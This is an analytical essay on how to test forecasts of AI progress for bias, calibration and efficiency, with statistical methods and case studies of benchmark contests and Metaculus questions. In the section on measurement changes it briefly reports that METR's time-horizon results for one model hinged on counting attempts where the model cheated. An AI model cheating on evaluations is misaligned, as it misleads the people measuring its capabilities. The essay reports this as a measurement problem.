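The fact must have been public at the time of the forecast, which takes some care to check when benchmark owners correct old scores. The analyst should also choose the fact before seeing the forecast errors. If the analyst tests twenty facts that are irrelevant to the errors and independent of each other, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant at the usual 5% level.

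A shared error isn't enough to show inefficiency either. Todd says he was among those who underestimated recent progress. The numbers he published in March 2025 for what a "continuation of trend" would imply by the end of 2026 were too low. Perhaps he and the others misread the trend, or perhaps progress sped up in a way nobody could have foreseen. To distinguish these explanations, we'd need a fact known in early 2025 that predicts the errors across many forecasts.

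With AI forecasters, we can run an experiment instead of a regression. Hindustan Times describes startups that give their systems snapshots of old data and rerun them on past events with different information. If adding a relevant report to the snapshot doesn't change the forecast, the system isn't using the report. The test is valid only if the system didn't learn the outcome during training.

### Why percentage scores need log-odds

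Percentage points worked in the example because every benchmark started near 30% and stayed well below 100%. Near the ceiling they mislead. If s is the score as a fraction, its log-odds are

ln(s ÷ (1 − s))

Suppose that the odds of solving a task quadruple every year, so the best score rises from 20% to 50%, 80% and then 94%. Every gain is 1.39 in log-odds, but the gains in percentage points are 30, 30 and 14, which makes progress appear to slow down. A forecaster who extended the first two gains in percentage points would have predicted 110% for the final year.

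The same problem distorts the tests. A forecast of 50% for a result of 80% is wrong by 30 percentage points, and a forecast of 80% for a result of 94% is wrong by 14, but the two errors are about the same size in log-odds. A forecaster who underestimated progress by the same amount in log-odds every year would therefore seem to improve in percentage points as scores approached 100%.

A score of 100% has infinite log-odds. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks have faulty answers, the real ceiling is 95%, so it is better to use ln(s ÷ (0.95 − s)). On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores 25%, so we should measure progress from 25%. We can combine several people's forecasts by taking the median on either scale, but to average them we have to convert each forecast to log-odds first.

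### Do revisions predict later revisions?

All of these regressions require outcomes, and for many AI questions the outcomes are years away. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, found a way to test forecasters before then, provided that they keep updating a forecast of the same thing. Let F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on be successive forecasts, and let Rₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁ be a revision. The test is the regression

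Rₜ₊₁ = α + βRₜ + v

For an efficient forecaster, β is zero. If she expects on Monday to raise her forecast on Friday, she should raise it on Monday. Today's forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts she might make tomorrow, so nothing she knows today can predict whether the next revision will be up or down on average.

Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of them, successive revisions were positively correlated, so forecasters who raised a forecast tended to raise it again. They seem to have incorporated new information gradually.

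Forecasters sometimes revise their predictions of AI progress repeatedly in the same direction. The Decoder reported in 2023 that Metaculus users expected a weak form of general AI in January 2026, about 25 years earlier than they had predicted in early 2020. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that people underreacted to each piece of news, but it could also occur if several unrelated surprises all happened to favor faster progress. We'd need many forecasts on different questions to separate these explanations.

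Strictly, the test applies only to probabilities and expected values. A median can drift predictably even when the forecaster uses all the available information, which matters for forecasts of when AI capabilities will arrive.

### Do revisions predict errors?

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, combined revisions with outcomes:

A − Fₜ = α + β(Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁) + v

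A positive β means the forecast didn't move far enough, and a negative β means it moved too far. When the regression uses a group's average forecast, the size of β shows how slowly the group takes in information.

For example, suppose that every month a fraction λ of a panel repeats last month's forecast, while the others give an up-to-date forecast E. The panel's average is

Fₜ = (1 − λ)E + λFₜ₋₁

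which we can rearrange as

E − Fₜ = [λ ÷ (1 − λ)] × (Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁)

The up-to-date forecast E is efficient, so the outcome equals E on average. It follows that β is λ ÷ (1 − λ). If half of the panel doesn't update, β is 1. When such a panel raises its forecast for a benchmark from 40% to 50%, we should expect a result of 60%.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found positive slopes for professional forecasters in the United States and other countries. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, an essay on this research, explains that rational people will produce the same pattern if each has limited or noisy information. Each panellist sensibly revises her forecast a little in response to her own evidence, so the average forecast moves only a little, although all the evidence together would justify a large revision.

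Individual forecasters can overreact to news even when their average forecast underreacts. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found this combination among professional forecasters of economic and financial variables. We should therefore run the regression separately for each member of an AI panel before recommending a remedy. If the median moves too slowly because members know different things, they should share their evidence. Telling every member to react more strongly would make their own forecasts worse. On a platform that displays the crowd's forecast, people can already see how others have moved, so a positive slope is harder to attribute to differences in what they know.

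### How far should a belief move?

A probability that jumps around a lot ought to end up somewhere. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a test. Let π₀, π₁, … , π_T be one person's successive probabilities for the same yes/no event. They define

movement M = the sum of (πₜ₊₁ − πₜ)²

uncertainty reduction R = π₀(1 − π₀) − π_T(1 − π_T)

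For anyone who updates rationally, the expected values of M and R are equal. The proof takes one step. If a probability changes from π to π′, some algebra gives

(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

A rational forecaster doesn't expect her probability to rise or fall on average, so π − π′ averages zero. Since 2π − 1 is fixed before she updates, the whole expression also averages zero, as does its sum over all the steps.

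Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with two coin tosses, where the event is two heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so M is 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to 0% and stays there, so M is 1/16. The average M is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

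Augenblick and Rabin studied more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved about 20% too much. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. In sports markets on Betfair, a large betting exchange, movement and uncertainty reduction were almost equal after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

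Sometimes a single series is enough to reject the hypothesis that a forecaster updates rationally. If the probability starts at 50%, a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of producing an M above 2.69. Suppose a forecaster gives a company a 50% chance of having the best model at the end of the year, then swings between 35% and 65% every week. Her M will be about 4.6 by the end of the year. However, a single series that hardly moves can't show that a forecaster ignored information, because there may have been no news.

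The test detects a tendency to drift back towards 50%, so it would miss a forecaster who went from 50% to 75% whatever the evidence. It can also miss opposite mistakes that cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. AI news contains a lot of weak evidence, such as rumours and small benchmark gains, and occasionally a very large jump. A forecaster could overreact to the rumours and underreact to the jumps, and her total movement might still look right. A better test would compare movement with uncertainty reduction separately for weeks with minor news and weeks with major news.

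### Does one forecast add anything to another?

Sometimes the known fact is another forecast. In the usual test, which The Economics Network attributes to Fair and Shiller, we regress the outcome on both:

A = α + β₁P₁ + β₂P₂ + v

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, describe forecast encompassing using a weighted average of two forecasts. If the best average gives all the weight to one forecast, that forecast encompasses the other, and a reader can ignore the other.

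In the benchmark example, a rival could have forecast that every benchmark would repeat last year's gain. Her mean squared error would have been 184, much worse than the original forecaster's 95. But the regression gives A = 2 + 1.13P₁ + 0.42P₂, where P₂ is last year's gain, so her forecast still seems to contain information that the better one left out. With five benchmarks, the evidence for this is only suggestive (p = 0.06).

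We can apply the same test to a panel of AI experts and a simple trend rule. This is worth doing even if the panel outperforms the rule, because simple algorithms are easy to run and often hard for individuals to beat. For yes/no questions, we can put the log-odds of both probabilities into a logistic regression that predicts the probability of the event. An AI forecaster that copies the market price should get a weight of about zero when the regression also includes that price.

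Harvey and colleagues warn that the standard version of the test is unreliable when errors aren't normally distributed. Benchmark forecasts probably have this problem, since many errors will be small but a few will be very large when a new kind of model comes out.

### How far ahead do forecasts remain informative?

Almost every forecaster does worse at longer lead times, but so does the baseline, so the size of the errors doesn't tell us when her forecasts stop being useful. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, look for the lead time h beyond which

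variance of (A − Pₕ) = variance of (A − μ)

where Pₕ is the forecast made h months or quarters ahead and μ is the long-run average of the outcomes. Beyond that point, readers could replace the forecast with the average and lose nothing. They examined an average of professional forecasts that has a reputation for accuracy. For economic growth, it was informative for only about two quarters ahead, averaged over the countries in their data.

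*How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, a Bank of Canada study of the same limit, notes that meteorologists generally don't publish forecasts beyond it. AI forecasters have no such custom and routinely publish forecasts for decades ahead, although nobody has established how far ahead their forecasts are informative.

The long-run average makes no sense as a baseline for a score that keeps rising. We can use a trend forecast B instead, with everything in log-odds, and run a regression for each lead time:

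A − B = α + β(P − B) + v

If β is positive, the forecaster's departures from the trend tend to be in the right direction. In the published version of their work, Breitung and Knüppel also reduce their test to a simple regression like this one.

Suppose a forecaster's typical errors are 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 in log-odds at three, six and twelve months, and the trend's are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. She beats the trend at six months but not at twelve. Her twelve-month forecasts are still useful if β is positive, but if β is zero, she would have done better to copy the trend. We should compare lead times on the same benchmarks, since people may choose easier questions for short lead times.

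### The moving date for "weakly general AI"

In January 2020, Anthony asked Metaculus users when a single AI system would first pass a fixed list of tests (*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*). Users have revised their forecasts ever since. The table shows the median forecast on five dates.

| Date of forecast | Median date | Days since previous row | Change in median (days) | Days from forecast to median |
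|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | | | 653 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 44 | −13 | 596 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 60 | +181 | 717 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 269 | +311 | 759 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 92 | −355 | 312 |

Between 31 August 2025 and 26 July 2026, a period of 329 days, the crowd's median forecast moved 492 days later. The crowd therefore appears to have expected a longer wait at the end of the period than at the start. The median then moved most of the way back in three months.

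Forecast dates normally move later when the predicted event hasn't happened yet. If a forecaster thinks the system has the same chance of arriving on any given day (a constant hazard), her median wait is always the same length. Each day without the system moves her median date one day later, so she would have moved it 329 days. By this standard, the crowd moved its median 163 days too far.

But the crowd's forecast didn't assume a constant hazard. On 31 August 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026 and a 75% chance by 5 June 2030. Interpolating between these dates puts 36% to 40% of the probability before 26 July 2026. A forecaster who learned only that the system hadn't arrived by then would have removed that probability and rescaled the rest. Her median would have moved about 815 days later, to July 2029. The crowd's median moved much less than that, as if the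 crowd had also received some good news about AI progress.

So the same 492 days can look like too much movement or too little, depending on the shape of the forecast. The assumption that people knew the system hadn't arrived is also doubtful. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed a 25% chance of arrival by 23 September 2026, a date already in the past. Some forecasters must have thought that a system had passed the tests, or not updated their forecasts.

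The crowd's probability that the system would arrive by a fixed date also changed much less than the movement in its median dates suggests. In August 2025, the crowd gave a 61% to 64% chance of arrival by 23 August 2028, depending on how we interpolate. In July 2026 the chance was 50%, because 23 August 2028 was then the median date. By late October it was between 61% and 65%. The probability was spread so thinly over the later years that a change of one percentage point could move the median by more than a month. Across these three dates, Augenblick and Rabin's M is at most about 0.04, which is far too small to reject rational updating.

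The dates alone can't show that the forecasters were irrational either. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational forecaster in some possible world. Wild swings in a rational forecaster's probabilities have to be rare because probabilities must stay between 0% and 100%, but dates have no such limits. Without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was, we can't tell whether a move of 492 days is large. Medians are even less constrained than expected values. The crowd also grew from 1,674 forecasters in August 2025 to about 1,800 a year later, so part of the movement may have come from new people rather than from anyone changing their mind.

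We would learn more from other Metaculus questions than from a longer look at this one. Between 30 October 2025 and 26 October 2026, the median date for the first "general" AI system, which must meet a stricter standard, moved from June 2033 to November 2030, while the median for the weak version moved only 44 days earlier. If only general news about AI progress had moved the forecasts, we might have expected the two dates to move more closely together. To test the crowd for inefficiency, we could take several dozen AI questions, record the probability of arrival by a fixed date at regular intervals, and check whether the revisions predict one another.

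## What can be concluded from few, related and late outcomes?

Several dozen settled AI questions can provide much less evidence than several dozen daily rain forecasts, because one new model can raise the scores on ten benchmarks at once. The questions that settle first are unrepresentative of all those asked, and the ones people care about most may not settle for decades. Benchmark owners also sometimes correct their tests after the forecasts have been made.

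### Benchmarks rise together

Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to four AI results that later happened, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. If the four results were independent, the probability of getting all of them would be

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.000031

or about 1 in 32,000. But three of the results were language models' scores on tests and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they all depended on how fast AI improved. In the extreme case, any pace fast enough for the least likely result is also fast enough for the other three. All four then happen whenever the least likely one does, which had a probability of 2.3%. That is still a bad miss, but it is about 740 times less surprising than 1 in 32,000.

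The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose the forecasters saw a one in four chance of rapid progress, and thought the four results could happen only in that case but were otherwise unrelated. The probability of all four happening together is then about 1 in 500. All three calculations fit the same four forecasts, so we can't tell how surprised the forecasters should have been. To know that, we would need their own joint probability for the four results, which is worth asking for in any survey on AI benchmarks.

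Treating related results as independent also exaggerates the differences between forecasters. If one forecaster gave each of four results twice the probability that another did, the first gave the whole set 16 times the probability if the results were independent, but only twice if they were fully dependent.

There is a standard formula for how much evidence related questions contain. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n questions tell us as much about an average as

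n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, forty questions are worth about 4.5, and no number of further questions would be worth more than five. Suppose a calibrated forecaster says 50% on all forty. The standard deviation of the observed frequency is 8 percentage points if the questions are independent and 23 points if they aren't.

The usual remedy is to group related questions into clusters and use a cluster bootstrap. In an ordinary bootstrap, we draw questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until we have a new set of the same size. We compute the score on the new set, repeat both steps thousands of times, and use the spread of the scores as a margin of error. In a cluster bootstrap, we draw whole clusters instead of single questions.

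The choice can reverse a verdict. Suppose a forecaster answers ten questions in each of four clusters, and her Brier scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.35, with little variation inside each cluster. Her average is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. If we draw single questions, the standard error is 0.02 and her lead looks solid. If we draw clusters, it is 0.064 and her lead could easily be luck. (With only four clusters, even that margin is rough.)

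Some related questions should be merged into one rather than clustered. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 100 questions, each asking whether a different cardinal will become pope. Someone who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, looks miscalibrated, because 20% of her 10% forecasts came true. Someone who gives every cardinal 1% looks perfectly calibrated. They treat this as a flaw in calibration as a measure, but the example also contains only one outcome, which is too few to judge calibration. If the questions are merged into one with 100 possible answers, the first forecaster scores better, because she gave the winner ten times the probability that the second did. Ten questions asking whether each of ten companies will have the best model in December should be merged in the same way.

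Clusters of related questions can be hard to identify. Bosse and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of their 1,499 automatically written questions within each topic, and it rated 70% of the pairs completely different. But 121 of the questions were about diplomacy in the Gaza war, and two such questions can name different people and events yet both depend on whether a ceasefire holds.

Related questions also reward gambling. Suppose twenty questions all depend on an election that is a coin toss. An honest forecaster says 50% on each and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who treats the election as decided gets either 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5, which is worse. But if ten gamblers each pick a side at random, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one gets a perfect score and ranks first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to structuring his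 answers to maximise his chance of winning.

They recommend testing forecasters in several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each, so that no single election affects every period. For AI questions, a block bootstrap can then resample whole periods, which keeps together all the questions affected by the same model release. Neither kind of bootstrap can help if every forecast dates from 2022, because both can only resample the three years that happened and can't show what would have happened if progress had been slower or faster.

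### The first events to happen are always early

Suppose someone forecasts 100 AI milestones, giving each an equal chance of happening in any year from 2026 to 2035, and that these probabilities are correct. Her median date for every milestone is the end of 2030. By the end of 2027, about 20 have happened, on average four years before their median dates. No milestone can be late before 2031, so anyone who lists the early ones at this point will find about 20 examples and no counterexamples, and will wrongly conclude that she expects progress much too late.

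The list would look much the same for a forecaster with the opposite bias, who expected progress too soon. If the milestones were spread evenly over 2026 to 2045, about 10 would have happened by the end of 2027, again all before her median dates. The list would therefore still suggest that she expected progress too late.

We should score every question at a fixed date, including the milestones that haven't happened. Suppose a forecaster gave each of 100 milestones a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2027. She was calibrated if 20 have happened by then, and too optimistic if only 10 have. (If the milestones are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see between 12 and 28 happen about 95% of the time.) We should choose the date in advance, since an analyst who picks it just after a big model release will find more milestones than usual. Scores for AI incidents need further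 corrections, even with a fixed date, because incidents may be rare and become public late.

Tests of AI forecasters have a version of the same problem. They often use only past questions that have already settled, and that selection can give away the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", from a test set that Danny Halawi and colleagues published in 2024. If the question has settled by January 2024, the answer must be yes, because a no would take until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had settled early, as had at least 10% in another. The selection can also reveal that the answer is no. If someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, a system that knows it is being tested in 2025 on settled questions can deduce that she didn't, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues would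 keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by the time of the test.

### When the measurement changes

A forecast can go from right to wrong because someone improved the measurement. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculates the task time horizon. Its curve-fitting had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every model's curve a little too flat and raised the 50% horizon for the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent results by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

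METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limitations, estimates that time horizons grew about sixfold in nine months. At that rate, 20% is about five weeks of progress. Five weeks hardly matters for a forecast about 2030, but it could easily reverse the answer to whether any model will pass a time horizon of ten hours by June.

The remaining uncertainty is larger than the correction. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, or about three and a half months of progress each way, mainly because the result depends on which tasks are in the suite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on all the tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone. The result also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed all of the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours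 to 9, because the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

The human times are also uncertain. When it released the current suite, METR (2026) reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The others have estimated times, and METR's later analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

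In June 2026, METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, equivalent to 16 months of progress at the earlier rate. METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours in March, so the two higher figures also depend on extending the curve well beyond the tasks. A forecast of 15 hours could have been too high or far too low, depending on the counting method, and even a skilled forecaster could not have known which.

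Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath the same month. The 40.7% score used to resolve the AI Digest's question about 2025 came from the earlier version and isn't directly comparable with scores on the corrected one.

Yes/no questions have measurement errors too, because the people or systems that settle them make mistakes. Bosse and colleagues had AI systems settle their questions and asked an expert to check 100 of the results. The expert found two wrong answers and two questions that should have been annulled. From this check, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). They also estimate that about 4% of their questions needed annulment, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus.

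Errors of this size hurt confident forecasters most. Suppose 5% of answers are recorded the wrong way round. Events with a true probability of 99% will then appear to happen about 94% of the time, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster will look overconfident. Under the logarithmic score, she would lose an average of 0.41 bits by saying 99% and 0.32 bits by saying 94%. The scoring rule is still proper for predicting what the record will show, but she no longer gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes about the event.

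A settlement rule should name the version of the benchmark and the method of analysis, including what counts as cheating. If the owner later publishes a correction, we should score the forecast under both versions. When the verdict depends on the version, or when the threshold lies well inside the measurement's confidence interval, we should call the outcome undecided and give no one credit for it. A forecaster's interval for a published time horizon should be wider than her interval for the model's true ability.

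### Do short-range records apply to long-range forecasts?

Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecast of artificial general intelligence has resolved, so nobody has a track record of forecasting it. They warn that someone may be well calibrated on whether a model will pass 90% on a benchmark next year but badly calibrated on when AI will match human intelligence. They also cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analyzed 95 past predictions about AI timelines and couldn't distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

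Even an accurate short-range record may reveal little about whose long-range forecasts are better. Suppose Dana thinks each year has a 2% chance of bringing AGI if it hasn't already arrived. Erik also says 2% for the first year but thinks the chance will grow by half every year. Dana's probability that AGI arrives within ten years is then 18%, while Erik's is 96%. If two years pass without AGI, Dana will have given that outcome a probability of 96% and Erik 95%, so the evidence will favour Dana by a factor of 1.01. After five years without AGI, the factor will still be only 1.19.

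In the tournament that supplied the four probabilities, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views on long-term risks, so short-run accuracy gave no reason to prefer the pessimists or the optimists. The two could still be correlated, because 38 settled questions, many of them related to one another, measure a person's accuracy poorly. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in measured accuracy, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation that can be distinguished from zero with 170 people.

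Part of the remedy is to wait until we can compare the same people's forecasts at one, three, five and eight years and see how quickly calibration and informativeness deteriorate. The tournament's next questions settle in 2030. In the meantime, we can look for short-range questions on which people with different long-range views disagree. Erik's view implies that something will soon start to accelerate, such as the share of AI research that AI systems do without help. If he and Dana assign very different probabilities to that happening next year, the outcome will be better evidence about their views on AGI than another year without AGI. If they agree on every question that settles soon, we can't test their disagreement soon.

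### Checking whether the answers fit together

Some forecasting errors can be detected before the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a model will pass some test by 2035 and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that none will. Her probabilities add up to 120%. If she lowers both by 10 percentage points, the sum of her two squared errors will fall by 0.02 whether or not a model passes. In general, if the probabilities of two opposite events add up to d more or less than 100%, moving each by d/2 so that they add up to 100% reduces the sum of squared errors by d²/2, whatever the outcome.

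We can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other before any outcome is known. The probability of AGI by 2030 can't exceed the probability of AGI by 2035, and the probabilities of a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes must add up to 100%. Conditional forecasts give a more demanding check. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that computing power will keep growing at its present rate, and puts AGI by 2035 at 70% if it does and 20% if it doesn't. Her overall probability of AGI by 2035 should be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50%. If she says 30%, at least one of her answers needs to change.

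AI forecasters often fail such checks. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, generated related versions of questions from ForecastBench and asked a GPT-5.1 system that could search the news to forecast each version separately. For pairs of opposite events, the squared gap between the sum of the two forecast probabilities and 1 averaged 0.047, equivalent to a gap of about 22 percentage points.

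However, ranking forecasters by consistency would be a mistake, because more consistent forecasts can be less accurate. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model reconcile the answers without special training, every violation disappeared but the Brier score got 4% worse. This is compatible with the guaranteed improvement. The guarantee requires a particular correction and applies to the pair of forecasts together, whereas Yuan and colleagues scored only the original question. Their own method trains a model to reconcile the forecasts using the forecaster's written reasoning. It removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, so most of the gain came from using the evidence better.

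A forecaster can also be perfectly consistent while knowing nothing. Cora, who chose her confident evenings at random, could say "90% rain, 10% dry" and "15% rain, 85% dry" without ever contradicting herself. Consistency checks can show that a set of forecasts about AGI contains errors, but passing them is weak evidence that the forecasts are good.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward effort on questions that won't resolve for decades, if ever. People with strong forecasting records are divided into two separate groups, and each person predicts the other group's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions.

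The method relies on the truth being the easiest answer for careful people to agree on. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. If the prize requires agreement, all three outcomes are stable, because anyone who departs from the others loses. But if two of the forecasters know that the third always researches the question carefully, and all three expect careful research to lead to the same number, those two do best by researching it carefully as well.

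Once people stop expecting the others to be unbiased, the method encourages dishonesty. In a simplified version of their model, a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize reports a weighted average of her own estimate and what she expects the others to say. Suppose she believes an AI milestone has a 40% chance, expects the others to say 20%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth. She will report 25%. A bigger prize would move her report closer to 20%.

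Karger and colleagues reply that nobody should expect a biased answer from forecasters with strong records. This reply is weaker for AI than for most subjects, because a panellist who knows that superforecasters gave the Olympiad result only a 2.3% chance has good reason to think the other group will be too cautious again.

Private information causes a similar problem, since forecasters gain nothing by using a fact that the other group won't know. Karger and colleagues suggest large groups that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large groups wouldn't help with unpublished results inside an AI company, because outsiders can't find them. The remaining dangers are laziness and collusion between friends in different groups, which organisers can reduce by monitoring the discussions and keeping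 membership anonymous.

In Karger and colleagues' first study, 1,284 people predicted ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned people to be offered prizes for accuracy, for closeness to a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. They measured squared errors relative to the lottery group, so lower scores are better. The median score was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the panel, and −0.34 for the lottery group. The difference between the first two could easily be chance. When the researchers scored the whole range of each forecast, people rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than those rewarded for accuracy (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03).

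The experiment shows that people will work hard to predict what good forecasters think, but it didn't test the full method. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that the participants were predicting a fixed expert panel rather than each other. The panel's prizes depended on what actually happened, and two groups forecasting AGI would have no such connection to the outcome. In the second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters did predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. Nobody can observe what would have happened under each policy, so agreement between the teams can't establish that they were right.

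Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range risks in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, and think it would be worthwhile even if it only improved planning for the next one to five years. That range is short enough to test the method properly on AI. Two panels could forecast several dozen AI milestones due within that period, with half of each panel rewarded for predicting the other panel's forecasts and half for predicting the outcomes. If the forecasters rewarded for predicting the other panel did as well as the rest on milestones that surprised both panels, the case for using the method on AGI would be stronger.

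## How have expert panels, superforecasters and crowds done on AI progress?

Since 2019, contests and surveys have collected numerical forecasts of AI progress from professional forecasters, AI researchers and the general public. Enough of these forecasts have resolved to give some evidence about bias and, in a few cases, calibration. But most of the studies cover only a handful of AI outcomes, and the direction of the errors depends at least as much on what people were forecasting as on who they were.

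### Benchmark contests from 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind on four benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people competed for prizes by predicting the best score on each benchmark at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The table shows how they did in the first year. A positive error means the result was higher than the forecast.

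| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | +1.94 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% | +0.45 |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −0.18 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the benchmarks independent, two or more misses out of four would have happened about 5% of the time. The prizes, which averaged about $20 per person per question, and the limit Hypermind's software put on how wide a forecast could be may partly explain the misses. The MATH record was also published on the day the question settled, so the forecast would have looked much better with a deadline one day earlier. But the crowd had expected MATH scores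 to pass 50% only in 2025, so it underestimated the pace of progress with either deadline.

A year later the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had entered his own forecasts this time, and the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's crowd was again far too low on MMLU, and there is good evidence that it ignored available information. In July 2022 its median was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out publicly that combining two existing techniques should already give about 74%, with a year still to go.

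These contests had four outcomes in one year and two in the next. That is enough to reveal a large bias or badly overconfident intervals, but not to show whether anyone was well calibrated.

The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament had many more questions, 111 in all. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had settled by June 2023, using the site's weighted forecast at the moment each question closed. To produce this forecast, Metaculus gives more weight to people with better records, then makes the result more extreme to compensate for common human biases.

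Over all 69 questions, the outcomes were spread evenly across the percentiles of the crowd's forecasts, as they should be for a calibrated forecaster. But the crowd made opposite errors on different kinds of questions, and these offset each other in the overall result. It underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. It also overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but that error could easily be due to chance.

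Prieto doubts that all of these measures have much to do with AI progress. One set of questions was about the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and aren't used to train AI. Counts of new papers over six months may depend on when conference deadlines fall.

The forecasts that were too optimistic were also badly overconfident. When a result fell below the crowd's median, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the crowd were calibrated, four times as many results should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

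To test informativeness, Prieto compared the forecasts with a baseline that spread its probability evenly over the whole range of possible answers, which is much easier to beat than a trend rule. About 70% of the forecasts beat this baseline, which has a logarithmic score of zero. The forecasts' average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's settled numeric questions. The AI questions may have been harder, or may have attracted less effort despite the prize money. Lead time made no detectable difference to the scores.

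Prieto also cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Correcting for this possible bias in August 2021 would have lowered the MATH forecast of 12.7%, which was already far too low.

### What does an average of 9.7% mean?

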